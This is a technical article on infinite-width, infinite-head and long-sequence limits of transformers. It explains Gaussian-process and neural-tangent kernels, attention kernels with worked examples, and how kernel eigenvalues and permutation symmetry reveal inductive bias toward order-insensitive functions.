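# Infinite-width and long-sequence limits as a way to study inductive bias in transformers

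## Inductive bias, infinite limits and the argument that connects them

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all current language models are transformers. Developers train one by adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. A large transformer has so many weights that it could fit the same examples with many functions, which give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. A transformer's inductive bias is the tendency of its architecture and training method to favor some of these functions over others.

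Most of what researchers know about this bias comes from experiments. One theoretical approach is to study the limit in which some dimension of the network or its input becomes infinitely large, because very large systems often obey simpler equations than moderately large ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares this approach to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and then apply to real volumes of gas.

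### The parts of a transformer

The input is a sequence of T tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. T is called the context length. For each token, the network looks up a vector of d numbers, called the token's embedding, and adds a positional encoding, a second vector that depends on the token's place in the sequence. The number d is the width of the network.

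An attention layer then moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between token a and token b is the dot product of a's query with b's key, divided by √n, where n (the head dimension) is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax function turns a's scores into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The output for token a is the average of all the value vectors under those weights:

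output(a) = Σ_b softmax_b( q_a · k_b / √n ) v_b

The division by √n comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. A sum of n independent random terms has a typical size of √n, so without the division the scores would grow with the head dimension and the softmax would put almost all its weight on a single token.

One such computation is called a head. A layer runs H heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs into a vector of width d. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the vector they started from (a residual connection), and a normalisation step keeps the numbers at a steady size. Together they make up one layer, and a transformer of depth D stacks D layers.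 In a language model, a last matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

None of the attention matrices depends on position. Without positional encodings, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, a property that *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls permutation equivariance. Word order enters through the positional encodings and, in most language models, through a mask that stops each token from attending to later ones.

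### Two rules that fit the same examples

If f(3) = 6, then f(4) could be 6 (f is constant), 7 (f adds three) or 8 (f doubles its input). Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) open *What they do when in doubt* with this puzzle and then give neural networks similar ones. In one, the training set has four strings of nine symbols, each with one symbol in the middle and four identical symbols on either side. The correct output is the middle symbol, which is also the fifth, so aaaabaaaa gives b. The rules "output the middle symbol" and "output the fifth symbol" agree on all four training strings but differ on longer or shorter ones. For aaaaabaaaaa, the first rule gives b and the second gives a.

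Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained a small transformer on the four strings 100 times from different random starts. It followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly on the test strings in 69% of the runs, and it did not follow the fifth-symbol rule perfectly in any run. A convolutional network, which slides a small filter along the sequence, followed the fifth-symbol rule in every run. Both had seen the same four examples, so the difference must come from the networks and how they learn.

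The transformer's choice is harder to guess on another of their tasks. They gave it one example, with a string of a's as input and an equally long string of b's as output, and tested it on strings of a's of other lengths. In more than 97% of runs, it repeated the memorised string of b's regardless of the input's length. Writing as many b's as there are a's would also have been a simple rule, so a preference for simple rules doesn't predict which of the two the transformer will choose.

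A bias of this kind is a tendency across training runs, and individual runs can vary widely. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks (an older design that reads one word at a time) to turn English statements into questions. The training examples were consistent both with moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front and with moving whichever auxiliary comes first. For one architecture, the share of test questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across runs that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples.

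Inductive bias depends on training as well as architecture. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) describes work by Murty and colleagues in which transformers came to generalise by sentence structure after long enough training. Some authors therefore use separate terms for the two influences. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) uses "inductive bias" for the effect of the architecture and "implicit bias" for that of the optimisation algorithm. A broad sense of "inductive bias" that covers both suits infinite limits better, since the equations of a limit contain both the architecture and the training rule.

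### What a network can compute, and what the data settle

Expressivity is the set of functions a network can compute for some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. A transformer with suitable weights could apply either the middle-symbol or the fifth-symbol rule to strings this short, so expressivity does not explain why it learned one rather than the other.

The gap between the two ideas can be extreme. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) considers functions whose output, on every input string, can be flipped by changing a single symbol. On sufficiently long inputs, the weight settings that compute such functions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random would compute one with probability zero. The paper takes this as a strong constraint on what trained transformers will generalise to.

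Behaviour that an observer attributes to inductive bias can also come from the training data. If the training set had included aaaaabaaaaa with its answer, it would have ruled out one of the two rules, and a network that used the other would have shown only that it fits its data. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) points out that when models trained on vast amounts of text respect grammatical structure, it is hard to tell whether the architecture favours structure or the models learned it from the text. This is why this line of work uses small artificial training sets.

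A strong bias toward simple features can help or hurt. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with plain feed-forward networks on noisy data whose features are parities (whether the number of ones among k chosen bits is odd or even). The transformers preferred simple features more strongly. They overfitted the noise less but had trouble learning complex features that predicted the label well, even with a lot of data.

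*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) lists several meanings that "simple" has had for transformers, including a short program and an output that seldom changes when one token does. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that the field still lacks descriptors precise enough to compare architectures without running them. Infinite limits are attractive because they can supply such a descriptor in the form of a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are.

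### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. Take a network with a single hidden layer of d units and one number x as input. Unit i multiplies x by a weight wᵢ, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, and contributes to the output with a weight aᵢ:

f(x) = (1/√d) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ x)

If all the weights are independent draws with mean zero and variance one, the output is a sum of d independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum, divided by √d, approaches a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution as d grows. The terms can have almost any distribution with finite variance, because each term contributes little to the total.

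The same holds for several inputs at once. The outputs f(x) and f(x′) share their weights and are therefore correlated. In the limit they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

K(x, x′) = E[ φ(wx) φ(wx′) ],

where E is the average over random w. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. Once the mean is zero, the kernel K describes it completely. Where K(x, x′) is large, random networks tend to give x and x′ similar outputs. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, credit the one-layer result to Neal in 1994 and list later extensions to deep, convolutional and attention networks; in attention, the heads can play the part of the hidden units.

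A Gaussian process can serve as a prior over functions, which describes how probable each function is before any data are seen. Bayes' theorem then updates this prior on the training examples. Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, identify the inductive bias of an infinitely large network with this prior. The identification depends on training the network by gradient descent on squared error, with added noise and weight decay. Run long enough, such training amounts to sampling from the updated distribution.

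### How a kernel predicts

For P training inputs x₁, …, x_P with labels y, the mean of the updated Gaussian process is

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with c = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

Here K without arguments is the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and I is the identity matrix. In this method, called kernel regression, every training example moves the prediction towards its own label, and examples more similar to x have a stronger effect. The inverse corrects for overlap, so that two near-copies of one example do not count double.

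The two rules for strings show that two kernels can match on all the training data and still give opposite predictions for a new string. One kernel equals +1 when two strings have the same middle symbol and −1 when they do not. A second kernel does the same with the fifth symbol. On the four training strings, the two kernels produce identical tables and therefore identical coefficients. With b coded as +1 and a as −1, each example's coefficient is its label divided by 4 + σ². For σ² = 1 and the new string aaaaabaaaaa, the middle-symbol kernel predicts +0.8, which means b, and the fifth-symbol kernel predicts −0.8, which means a.

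A transformer's kernel is a mixture of many such preferences, and mathematicians separate them by finding its eigenfunctions. These are the functions that the kernel, averaged over the distribution of inputs, merely multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. For a large training set, Lavie and colleagues give the fraction of each eigenfunction in the target that the trained predictor recovers, its learnability, as

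λ / (λ + σ²/P).

A function with λ = 0 cannot be learned from any amount of data. With σ² = 1, a function with λ = 0.1 is half learned after 10 examples and nine-tenths learned after 90, while one with λ = 0.001 is half learned only after 1,000. For the middle-symbol kernel λ is 1, and with P = 4 the formula gives the 0.8 in the example above. Eigenvalues rank functions by how much data it takes to learn them, which is much more precise than saying that some functions are simple.

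### Lazy limits and feature-learning limits

Ordinary gradient descent, without the added noise, also leads to kernel regression if the network is wide enough. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) show why in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, using the one-layer network above. Each weight starts at a size of about 1 and moves by about 1/√d during training, so in a very wide network no single weight moves noticeably. But there are about d weights, and changing one changes the output by about 1/√d times as much. The combined effect is d × 1/√d × 1/√d = 1, so the output changes by a finite amount even though each hidden unit barely changes.

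Under these conditions the output is a linear function of the weights. Training on squared error in small steps then gives, on average over random starts, the regression formula again, with σ² = 0 and a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Its value at x and x′ is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to all the weights. A limit is called lazy if the internal representations stay fixed, so that the network acts as a fixed kernel method.

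Unlike networks in the lazy limit, real networks adapt their internal representations to the task, and Simon and colleagues note that linearised networks often overestimate how much data a task needs. The remedy they describe is to divide the output by d instead of √d. The network's output then starts at zero everywhere, and its weights have to move further to fit the data. The representations change by a finite amount at any width, which makes this a feature-learning limit, and the kernel changes with them during training instead of being fixed in advance. Maximal-update parameterisation, or muP, extends the idea to deep networks.

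A finite network can behave in either way. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell.

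### Which sizes go to infinity

Width is one of several sizes a theorist can let grow. The table lists the main ones, with their values in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's middle-symbol experiment to show how far from infinity a real model can be.

| Size | Letter | Value in the middle-symbol experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Width | d | 16 |
| Heads per layer | H | 8 |
| Head dimension | n | 2, if the heads share the width equally |
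| Depth | D | 1 layer to read the input, 1 to write the output |
| Context length | T | 9 in training, 5 to 13 in tests |
| Training examples | P | 4 |

The feed-forward layers have a hidden size of their own, 512 in this model, which theorists usually let grow along with d.

The term "infinite transformer" can refer to different limits. Sometimes the order of the limits doesn't matter. With sensible scaling, for example, width and depth can go to infinity in either order. In many other settings, the result depends on the ratio between the quantities that go to infinity. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the number of training examples, P, stays fixed, the network can fit its training set perfectly, and the limit no longer shows how error falls as models grow. Theorists can study that question in a proportional limit, where the number of parameters and P both go to infinity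 with their ratio held fixed.

The limit also depends on how each layer's contribution scales with depth. As the number of layers D grows, each layer has to contribute less, or the sum of contributions grows without bound. A token's vector changes smoothly from layer to layer if each contribution shrinks like 1/D, but moves randomly, as in Brownian motion, if it shrinks like 1/√D. Simon and colleagues cite work by Dey and colleagues in which transformers under these two scalings converged to qualitatively different solutions, and say it is unclear which limit matters more.

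### The argument and where it could fail

The case for learning about real transformers from infinite ones rests on three premises:

1. In the limit, theorists can write down and solve the equations for the trained network's predictions.
2. The solution shows which functions the network prefers.
3. Finite transformers, trained in the usual way, prefer the same functions.

If all three hold, we can infer the inductive bias of a real network from a calculation about an infinite one. Each can fail on its own, so each needs separate evidence.

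Solvability is the safest of the three when the loss is squared error and the kernel is fixed. It fails if the limit does not exist. Golikov and colleagues show that this happens under the weight scaling common in practice, where the tangent kernel at the start of training grows in proportion to the width. It also fails if the limit exists but nobody can compute it. Language models train on a classification loss, and when Adlam and colleagues moved from regression to classification, they no longer had a closed formula and had to draw samples instead. Even the closed formula requires inverting a P × P matrix, which takes compute that grows with the cube of P. Feature-learning limits are harder still to solve, because their kernel depends on the whole course of training.

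An exact solution may not reveal which functions a transformer prefers. The eigenfunctions still have to be found and described in understandable terms, and if the eigenvalues were nearly equal, there would be no preference to report. The eigenfunctions also depend on the distribution of inputs, not just the architecture. Lavie and colleagues get their sharpest results by assuming that this distribution stays the same when tokens are reordered. If the ranking of functions changed completely from one realistic dataset to the next, it would be a poor description of transformers in general.

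The argument depends most on the step from infinite to finite networks. Simon and colleagues name a related belief the Discretization Hypothesis: practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, and finite size typically makes them perform worse but require less compute. They say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and that a general benefit that only finite size can provide would refute it. For the argument about inductive bias, it would be enough instead if a finite transformer ranked functions in the same order as its limit, even if it performed worse. This premise would be false if finite transformers readily learned functions that the limit cannot learn.

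The theorems in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* imply that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, a function whose output depends only on the first symbol of the input. In the paper's experiments, however, transformers learned FIRST at practical input lengths. The general bias the theorems describe did persist after training, so the theory is not simply wrong. But the theorems apply to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than any used in practice. A theorist who wants to apply a limit to a real model therefore has to show at what size it starts to hold.

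## Attention with infinitely many heads as a Gaussian process

The standard proofs that a wide random network behaves as a Gaussian process fail for attention. In *Infinite attention*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) traced the failure to the matrix of attention scores and fixed it by letting the number of heads grow along with the width.

### Why width alone is not enough

In an ordinary layer, each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the d units in the layer below, with its own random weights. Given the values of those units, the coordinates are independent Gaussians whose shared variance is the average of the squared unit values. This average converges to a constant as d grows, so in the limit the coordinates are independent even without conditioning on the unit values. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

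Attention has no such average. Let S be the T × T table of scores in one head, and A the table of attention weights that the softmax produces from S. Given the tokens and A, the output coordinates are again independent Gaussians, but their variance depends on A. A has T² entries however wide the network is. Increasing the head dimension n adds terms to each score, but under the usual division by √n, the score keeps the same typical size and stays random. Every output coordinate uses the same random A, so the coordinates remain dependent at any width.

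Suppose an input has two tokens, whose vectors have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 in each coordinate. If a head gives weight w to the first token and 1 − w to the second, its output has variance

w² + (1 − w)² + 2 · 0.5 · w(1 − w) = 1 − w(1 − w).

This variance is 1 when the head attends to a single token and 0.75 when it splits its weight evenly. If a network draws w near 1/2, all its coordinates have low variance, so the squares of two coordinates are correlated even though the coordinates themselves are not. Two of the standard proofs therefore don't apply here, because one requires such squares to become uncorrelated in the limit and the other requires the variance, given the input, to converge to a fixed value.

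The result is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. In a simulation by Hron and colleagues at width 1,000, the distribution of a single head's output differed visibly from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. With 100 heads, the difference was no longer visible.

### From random scores to a Gaussian output

The fix uses the central limit theorem twice, once inside each head and once across heads. Let k_ab(x, x′) be the covariance, in any one coordinate, between token a of input x and token b of input x′ as they enter the layer. The query, key and value weight matrices have independent random entries with variance 1/d, so the entries of the queries, keys and values have the same covariances as those of the tokens.

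The score that token a gives to token i is a sum of n products, each of a query entry and a key entry, divided by √n. The products have mean zero because the query and key matrices are independent. As n grows, the scores become jointly Gaussian, and their covariance factorises:

Cov( S_ai(x), S_bj(x′) ) = k_ab(x, x′) · k_ij(x, x′).

Two scores from the same head are therefore strongly correlated if the attending tokens a and b are alike and the attended tokens i and j are alike. Scores from different heads are independent in the limit.

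The layer then combines its H heads through a random output matrix. This adds H contributions and divides the sum by √H. Given the layer's input, the contributions are independent draws from one distribution, so the central limit theorem applies even though that distribution is not Gaussian. Golikov and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which each head outputs a single number and takes the place of a hidden unit in the one-layer network.

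With infinitely many heads the output is a Gaussian process with covariance

K_ab(x, x′) = Σ_ij k_ij(x, x′) · E[ A_ai(x) A_bj(x′) ],

where E is the average over random heads. The similarity of tokens i and j counts in proportion to how much a random head attends both from a to i in the first input and from b to j in the second. Hron and colleagues prove this with the width, head dimension and number of heads all going to infinity together. Their proof goes up the network one layer at a time, so it also covers stacks that mix attention with feed-forward or convolutional layers.

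For softmax, nobody has a closed formula for the average over heads. It has to come from numerical integration or from random draws. Hron and colleagues therefore also studied identity attention, which uses the raw scores as weights without any softmax. The average is then just the covariance of two scores, and the kernel becomes

K_ab(x, x′) = k_ab(x, x′) · Σ_ij k_ij(x, x′)².

In the two-token example, k is the table [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The squares of its entries sum to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5, so identity attention multiplies every entry by 2.5.

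Hron and colleagues describe this multiplier as a constant that disappears if layer normalisation follows. That is true within one input, but their formulas leave a factor between two different inputs even after normalisation. Take three unrelated tokens u, v and w, each with variance 1, and compare the sequences (u, v) and (u, w). The multiplier is 2 for each sequence with itself and 1 between them. After normalisation, the token u has a similarity of 0.5 across the two sequences, because they share only half their tokens. The kernel therefore compares tokens in context, so a label attached to u in one sequence has less influence on u in a sequence with different content.

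### What division by n does instead

In 2019 Greg Yang, whose theorem Hron and colleagues restate, got a Gaussian limit without needing many heads by dividing the scores by n instead of √n. A score is then an average of n products with mean zero, and it converges to zero. The softmax of a row of zeros gives every token the weight 1/T. The layer computes a plain average of the value vectors, whatever the input, and the kernel is

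K_ab(x, x′) = (1/T²) Σ_ij k_ij(x, x′).

For the two tokens, this is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.75 in every entry. All positions have identical outputs, and the queries and keys have no effect.

Attention can still be non-uniform when the scores are divided by n, provided the query and key matrices are equal at initialization. Token a's score for token i then converges to k_ai(x, x), the similarity of the two tokens. The attention weights are the softmax of these similarities, so they are no longer random, and each token attends most to the tokens most similar to it.

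The table compares the four kernels on the two-token input. The softmax row comes from numerical integration of the covariance formula.

| Attention layer | Variance of one output, K₁₁ | Covariance of the two outputs, K₁₂ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tokens as they enter) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity, scores over √n, infinitely many heads | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Softmax, scores over √n, infinitely many heads | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
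| Softmax, scores over n, separate query and key matrices | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Softmax, scores over n, equal query and key matrices | 0.765 | 0.735 | 0.96 |

In this example, random softmax attention comes close to plain averaging even under the standard scaling. A typical random head spreads its weight over both tokens, so both positions get nearly the same mixture. Larger query and key weights would make the heads more selective. Identity attention leaves the correlation between the two positions unchanged.

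Division by √n still allows attention to reproduce the kernel of a convolution, which division by n generally rules out. If a convolution looks at the left and right neighbours of each position, its kernel compares a's left neighbour with b's left neighbour, and right with right, but never left with right. Random heads could reproduce this if half of them attended only to the left and half only to the right, because the two weights in the covariance formula always come from the same head. Fixed weights of 1/2 on each neighbour would also bring in the left–right comparisons. Hron and colleagues prove that no choice of fixed weights yields the convolution kernel in general, while some distribution of random scores does. They do not claim that ordinary initialisation produces that distribution.

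### The tangent kernel

The covariance K is the kernel for Bayesian updating. For ordinary gradient descent in the lazy limit, the neural tangent kernel, Θ, takes its place. Let θ_ab be the tangent kernel of the layers below. For identity attention with scores over √n, and with x and x′ left out for brevity, Hron and colleagues find

Θ_ab = 4K_ab + 2k_ab Σ_ij k_ij θ_ij + θ_ab Σ_ij k_ij².

The query, key, value and output matrices each contribute one K_ab. The remaining terms come from training the layers below. If attention is the first layer and the token embeddings stay fixed, θ is zero and Θ is four times K, so gradient descent and Bayesian updating favour the same functions.

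With scores over n and equal query and key matrices at the start, the formula is

Θ_ab = 2K_ab + Σ_ij A_ai A_bj θ_ij.

The query and key matrices no longer contribute, so in this lazy limit training changes the content that a layer passes on but not where it attends. Division by n has quite different consequences in limits where features keep learning. Dividing by √n instead lets the queries and keys contribute, because the scores in any one head barely change but these small changes add up over infinitely many heads. The theorem behind both formulas concerns the kernel at the start of training, and it is a separate claim that the kernel then stays constant.

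### A finite number of heads

Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, argue that the infinite-head limit describes practical transformers poorly because such models usually have between 1 and 128 heads. They kept the number of heads H fixed, divided by √n as usual, and let only the width grow, with the head dimension equal to the width.

Their limit has two levels. The scores of all heads converge to Gaussian variables with the covariance that Hron and colleagues found, and these variables are independent of the values. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian:

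output(a) = Σ_h Σ_j A_aj^(h) v_j^(h),

where h runs over the heads and each v_j^(h) is a Gaussian value, already multiplied by the output matrix. Since the scores are themselves random, the overall distribution is a mixture with heavier tails than a Gaussian. For four uncorrelated tokens of variance 1, a single head's output has a variance anywhere between 0.25, if it attends evenly, and 1, if it attends to one token.

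Sakai and colleagues checked the formula by simulation with four tokens and 50,000 random draws per distribution. With two heads, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distribution and the predicted limit shrank steadily as the width increased from 16 to 64, 256 and 1,024. At width 256, the prediction matched histograms for both 1 and 256 heads. They also tested the arrangement that real models use, in which each head is much narrower than the network. With a head dimension of 64, the agreement remained close for 1, 4 and 16 heads at widths of 64, 256 and 1,024 respectively.

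Apart from a factor for the number of heads, the mixture has the same covariance as the infinite-head process. The two limits differ only in the shape of the distribution, and this difference shrinks as the number of heads grows. For a sum of H independent heads, excess kurtosis, which measures heavy tails, falls in proportion to 1/H. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, so a single output coordinate of one of its layers should be close to Gaussian before training. The objection is stronger for models with few heads, such as the original transformer, which has eight.

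The number of heads matters for inductive bias because it determines whether data can alter the kernel. With infinitely many heads, the attention scores are averaged over, so the prior over functions has a single kernel that the training examples cannot change. With finitely many heads, each draw of the scores gives its own kernel. Conditioning on the training labels raises the probability of the draws that make those labels likely, so the data partly select the attention pattern.

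Sakai and colleagues prove their result for a single layer at initialisation. They describe the extension to several layers, and to training, as difficult.

### How position enters the kernel

The sum in the identity-attention kernel runs over all pairs of tokens, so the order of the tokens makes no difference to it. Positional encodings change this. Hron and colleagues let the encodings be random vectors, the same for every input, with covariance R_ab between positions a and b. Adding them to the tokens, with suitable scaling, or appending them replaces k in the formulas by

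α k_ab(x, x′) + (1 − α) R_ab,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much content counts relative to position. The output is still a Gaussian process.

Without encodings, the multiplier Σ_ij k_ij² between the sequences (u, v) and (v, u), again with unrelated tokens of variance 1, is 2, the same as between (u, v) and itself. If each position has its own independent encoding, so that R is the identity matrix, and α = 0.5, the multiplier between (u, v) and itself is still 2. Between (u, v) and (v, u), all four entries of the new table are 0.5, so the multiplier falls to 1. The reversed sequence is now less similar under the kernel, and a label on one order has less influence on predictions for the other.

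Independent encodings distinguish positions but carry no notion of distance. Hron and colleagues got better results with structured encodings, whose covariance for text is

R_ab = ρ exp(−φ r²).

Here r is the distance between the relative positions of the two tokens, and ρ and φ are constants. For the fourth token of seven and the second of nine, r = 4/7 − 2/9 ≈ 0.35. With ρ = 1 and φ = 2.5, the paper's values for text, R is about 0.74. Tokens at similar relative positions count as similar, even in sequences of different lengths. For images, r² is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical distances, relative to the size of the image.

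The encodings can go into the queries and keys only, or into the values as well. When the scores are divided by n and the query and key matrices are equal, structured encodings in the queries and keys make each token attend more to its neighbours. If the matrices are separate, the scores vanish under this scaling with or without encodings, so the encodings cannot influence where the layer attends.

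### Kernel accuracies in 2020

Hron and colleagues then used attention kernels in the regression formula to make predictions without training a network. Their main benchmark was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each attention kernel corresponded to a network of eight convolutional layers with one attention layer on top. They compared the attention kernels with kernels that average over pixels, either across the whole image (global pooling) or within neighbourhoods (local pooling), and took the results for the pooling kernels from Yu and colleagues.

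| Kernel | Gaussian process, test accuracy | Tangent kernel, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling or attention | 65.54% | 66.27% |
| Global average pooling | 77.85% | 77.39% |
| Local average pooling | 80.36% | 79.71% |
| Structured attention | 80.55% | 79.93% |
| Residual attention | 80.72% | 80.10% |

The 80.72% accuracy was a modest record at the time for Gaussian processes without trainable kernels or elaborate preprocessing. That is 36 more photographs out of 10,000 classified correctly than with local pooling.

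It is also weak evidence about the infinite-head limit, because both attention kernels in the table divide the scores by n. The structured kernel uses softmax weights that depend on content and position. The residual kernel adds a skip connection and sets its attention weights by position alone:

K_ab = α k_ab + (1 − α) Σ_ij R_ai k_ij R_bj.

The best kernel thus did not use content to decide where to attend, although attending by content distinguishes attention from convolution and pooling. Hron and colleagues tested the softmax kernel with √n scaling only on a small problem, with 2,000 training images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The amount of computation is one obstacle to larger tests. The covariance formula needs k_ij for every pair of pixels, and a full CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so each pair of images requires a table of about a million entries.

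On IMDb, a dataset of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the structured kernel reached 86.09% accuracy with 25,000 training reviews. A kernel that averaged the word vectors and applied feed-forward layers to the average reached 85.82%, which is about 67 fewer correct classifications per 25,000 reviews. Linear regression on the average alone reached 84.98%. Hron and colleagues quote 97.4% for the best trained model, from a 2019 paper by Thongtan and Phienthrakul.

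A kernel's accuracy gives some information about its bias. For a given number of examples, a kernel predicts well if the functions it learns early (those with large eigenvalues) make up most of the target. On CIFAR-10, the attention kernels with structured encodings clearly beat the plain attention kernel in smaller tests, which suggests that a bias toward nearby pixels suits photographs. But kernels with different biases can reach the same accuracy, so accuracy alone does not identify which functions a kernel is biased toward. It also cannot separate the attention layer's bias from that of the eight convolutional layers beneath it, which are already biased toward local patterns.

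Much of the accuracy on IMDb came from the word vectors, which GloVe had derived from 840 billion tokens of text. Hron and colleagues suspected that such good vectors hid the differences between architectures, so they repeated the comparison with 3,200 training reviews and two sets of vectors. With the original vectors, all the Gaussian-process kernels scored between 83.6% and 84.7%. With vectors derived from only 6 billion tokens, averaging followed by feed-forward layers fell to 74.4%, while the convolutional kernel kept 81.0% and the attention kernel 80.9%. The architecture's own bias therefore added more than six percentage points when the inputs were poor. Attention and convolution did equally well, though, and the models in the attention group could also include convolutional layers.

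Comparisons between kernels may not carry over to finite networks. Hron and colleagues trained finite attention networks on CIFAR-10 and found a large benefit from dropping the softmax. With layer normalisation at the output, validation accuracy was 71.7% for softmax and 79.6% for identity attention. Among the kernels, softmax did marginally better, so choosing by kernel accuracy would have meant picking the worse option for the trained network. The comparison isn't exact, since the finite networks divided their attention scores by √n and the softmax kernels divided them by n.

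## The preference for functions that ignore token order

A kernel's eigenvalues, unlike benchmark accuracy, show which functions it is biased towards. Lavie and colleagues use them to argue that an infinitely wide transformer needs fewer examples to learn functions that depend less on token order.

### How a kernel ranks functions

Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a kernel's eigenfunctions and λ₁, λ₂, … their eigenvalues. Write the target function as a sum of eigenfunctions with weights g₁, g₂, …. The average prediction of kernel regression, over training sets of P examples, is then

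f(x) = Σᵢ [ λᵢ / (λᵢ + σ²/P) ] gᵢ φᵢ(x).

The learned function contains each component of the target multiplied by that component's learnability. Learning a component takes about P = σ²/λ examples, which is when its learnability reaches one half.

A small example shows how this can produce a preference about order. Suppose a sequence has T tokens, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and take the kernel

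K(x, x′) = ½ · (1/T) Σ_a x_a x′_a + ½ · (1/T) (Σ_a x_a)(Σ_b x′_b).

The first term compares the two sequences position by position, and the second compares only their totals. The total Σ_a x_a is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ½ + 1/(2T). Every contrast between positions, such as x₁ − x₂, is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1/(2T), and there are T − 1 independent contrasts. For T = 100, the eigenvalues are 0.505 for the total and 0.005 for each contrast. With σ² = 1, the total is half learned after 2 examples, while each contrast is half learned after 200.

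Most targets combine a part that ignores token order with a part that depends on it. For example, the value of the first token, x₁, is the average of all the tokens plus the difference between x₁ and that average. At T = 100, the average accounts for only 1% of the variance of x₁, so learning x₁ also takes about 200 examples. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) calls the match between a target and the leading eigenfunctions task-model alignment, and shows that it determines how many examples a task needs.

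The formula with σ²/P is an approximation that works best for large training sets and a large σ². At σ² = 0 it would imply that a single example is enough to learn every function with a positive eigenvalue. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, replace σ²/P by a constant κ that solves

P = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) + σ²/κ.

With T = 100, no noise and 50 examples, κ is about 0.005 in the small example, so the kernel learns 99% of the total and about half of each contrast. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also prove, without approximation, that the learnabilities of a complete set of orthogonal functions add up to at most P. A kernel that learns some functions quickly can therefore learn less of the others.

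### The argument from symmetry

Lavie and colleagues study a single-block transformer with learned positional encodings, an attention layer, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and a linear readout. It has no residual connections or normalisation. The input is T context tokens followed by one final token, and the network predicts the next token from its output at that last position. The number of heads and the head dimension are infinite, so the untrained network is a Gaussian process.

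The kernel K(x, x′) stays the same if we shuffle the context tokens of x and x′ in the same way. This symmetry holds because the context positions are interchangeable before training. None of the weight matrices depends on position, and the initial positional encodings are independent draws from the same distribution. The final token must keep its place because it alone provides the query.

A symmetric kernel can still depend on token order. Shuffling only one of the two inputs changes K(x, x′), as it did for the sequences (u, v) and (v, u) in the previous section. Each random network has its own encodings and can respond to order, but the distribution over networks favours no particular order. Without positional encodings, every network would ignore order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that such a network cannot solve any task whose expected loss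 changes when the tokens are reordered. *Approximation of Permutation Invariant Polynomials by Transformers* (2025) cites a 2019 result that transformers with positional encodings can approximate any continuous function of the sequence, including order-dependent ones. The symmetry therefore affects what the network learns quickly, not what it can express. The argument only needs the symmetry to hold for the prior, so training can also break it by giving the positions different encodings.

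Suppose that the data are symmetric too, so that every reordering of a context is as likely as the original. Shuffling the tokens inside an eigenfunction then gives another eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue, because shuffling changes neither the kernel nor the data distribution. In the small example, shuffling can turn x₁ − x₂ into x₅ − x₉. Shuffling and adding can produce every contrast from any one of them, but never the total. The contrasts form an irreducible representation, which is a smallest set of functions closed under shuffling and adding. They all share one eigenvalue, and the representation's dimension, the number of independent functions it contains, is T − 1.

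The same type of representation can occur more than once. The product of the total with x₁ − x₂ behaves under shuffling just as x₁ − x₂ does, so the kernel can mix the two, and symmetry alone does not determine how. The result is two sets of T − 1 eigenfunctions, each with its own eigenvalue. The argument requires only that the functions within each set share an eigenvalue.

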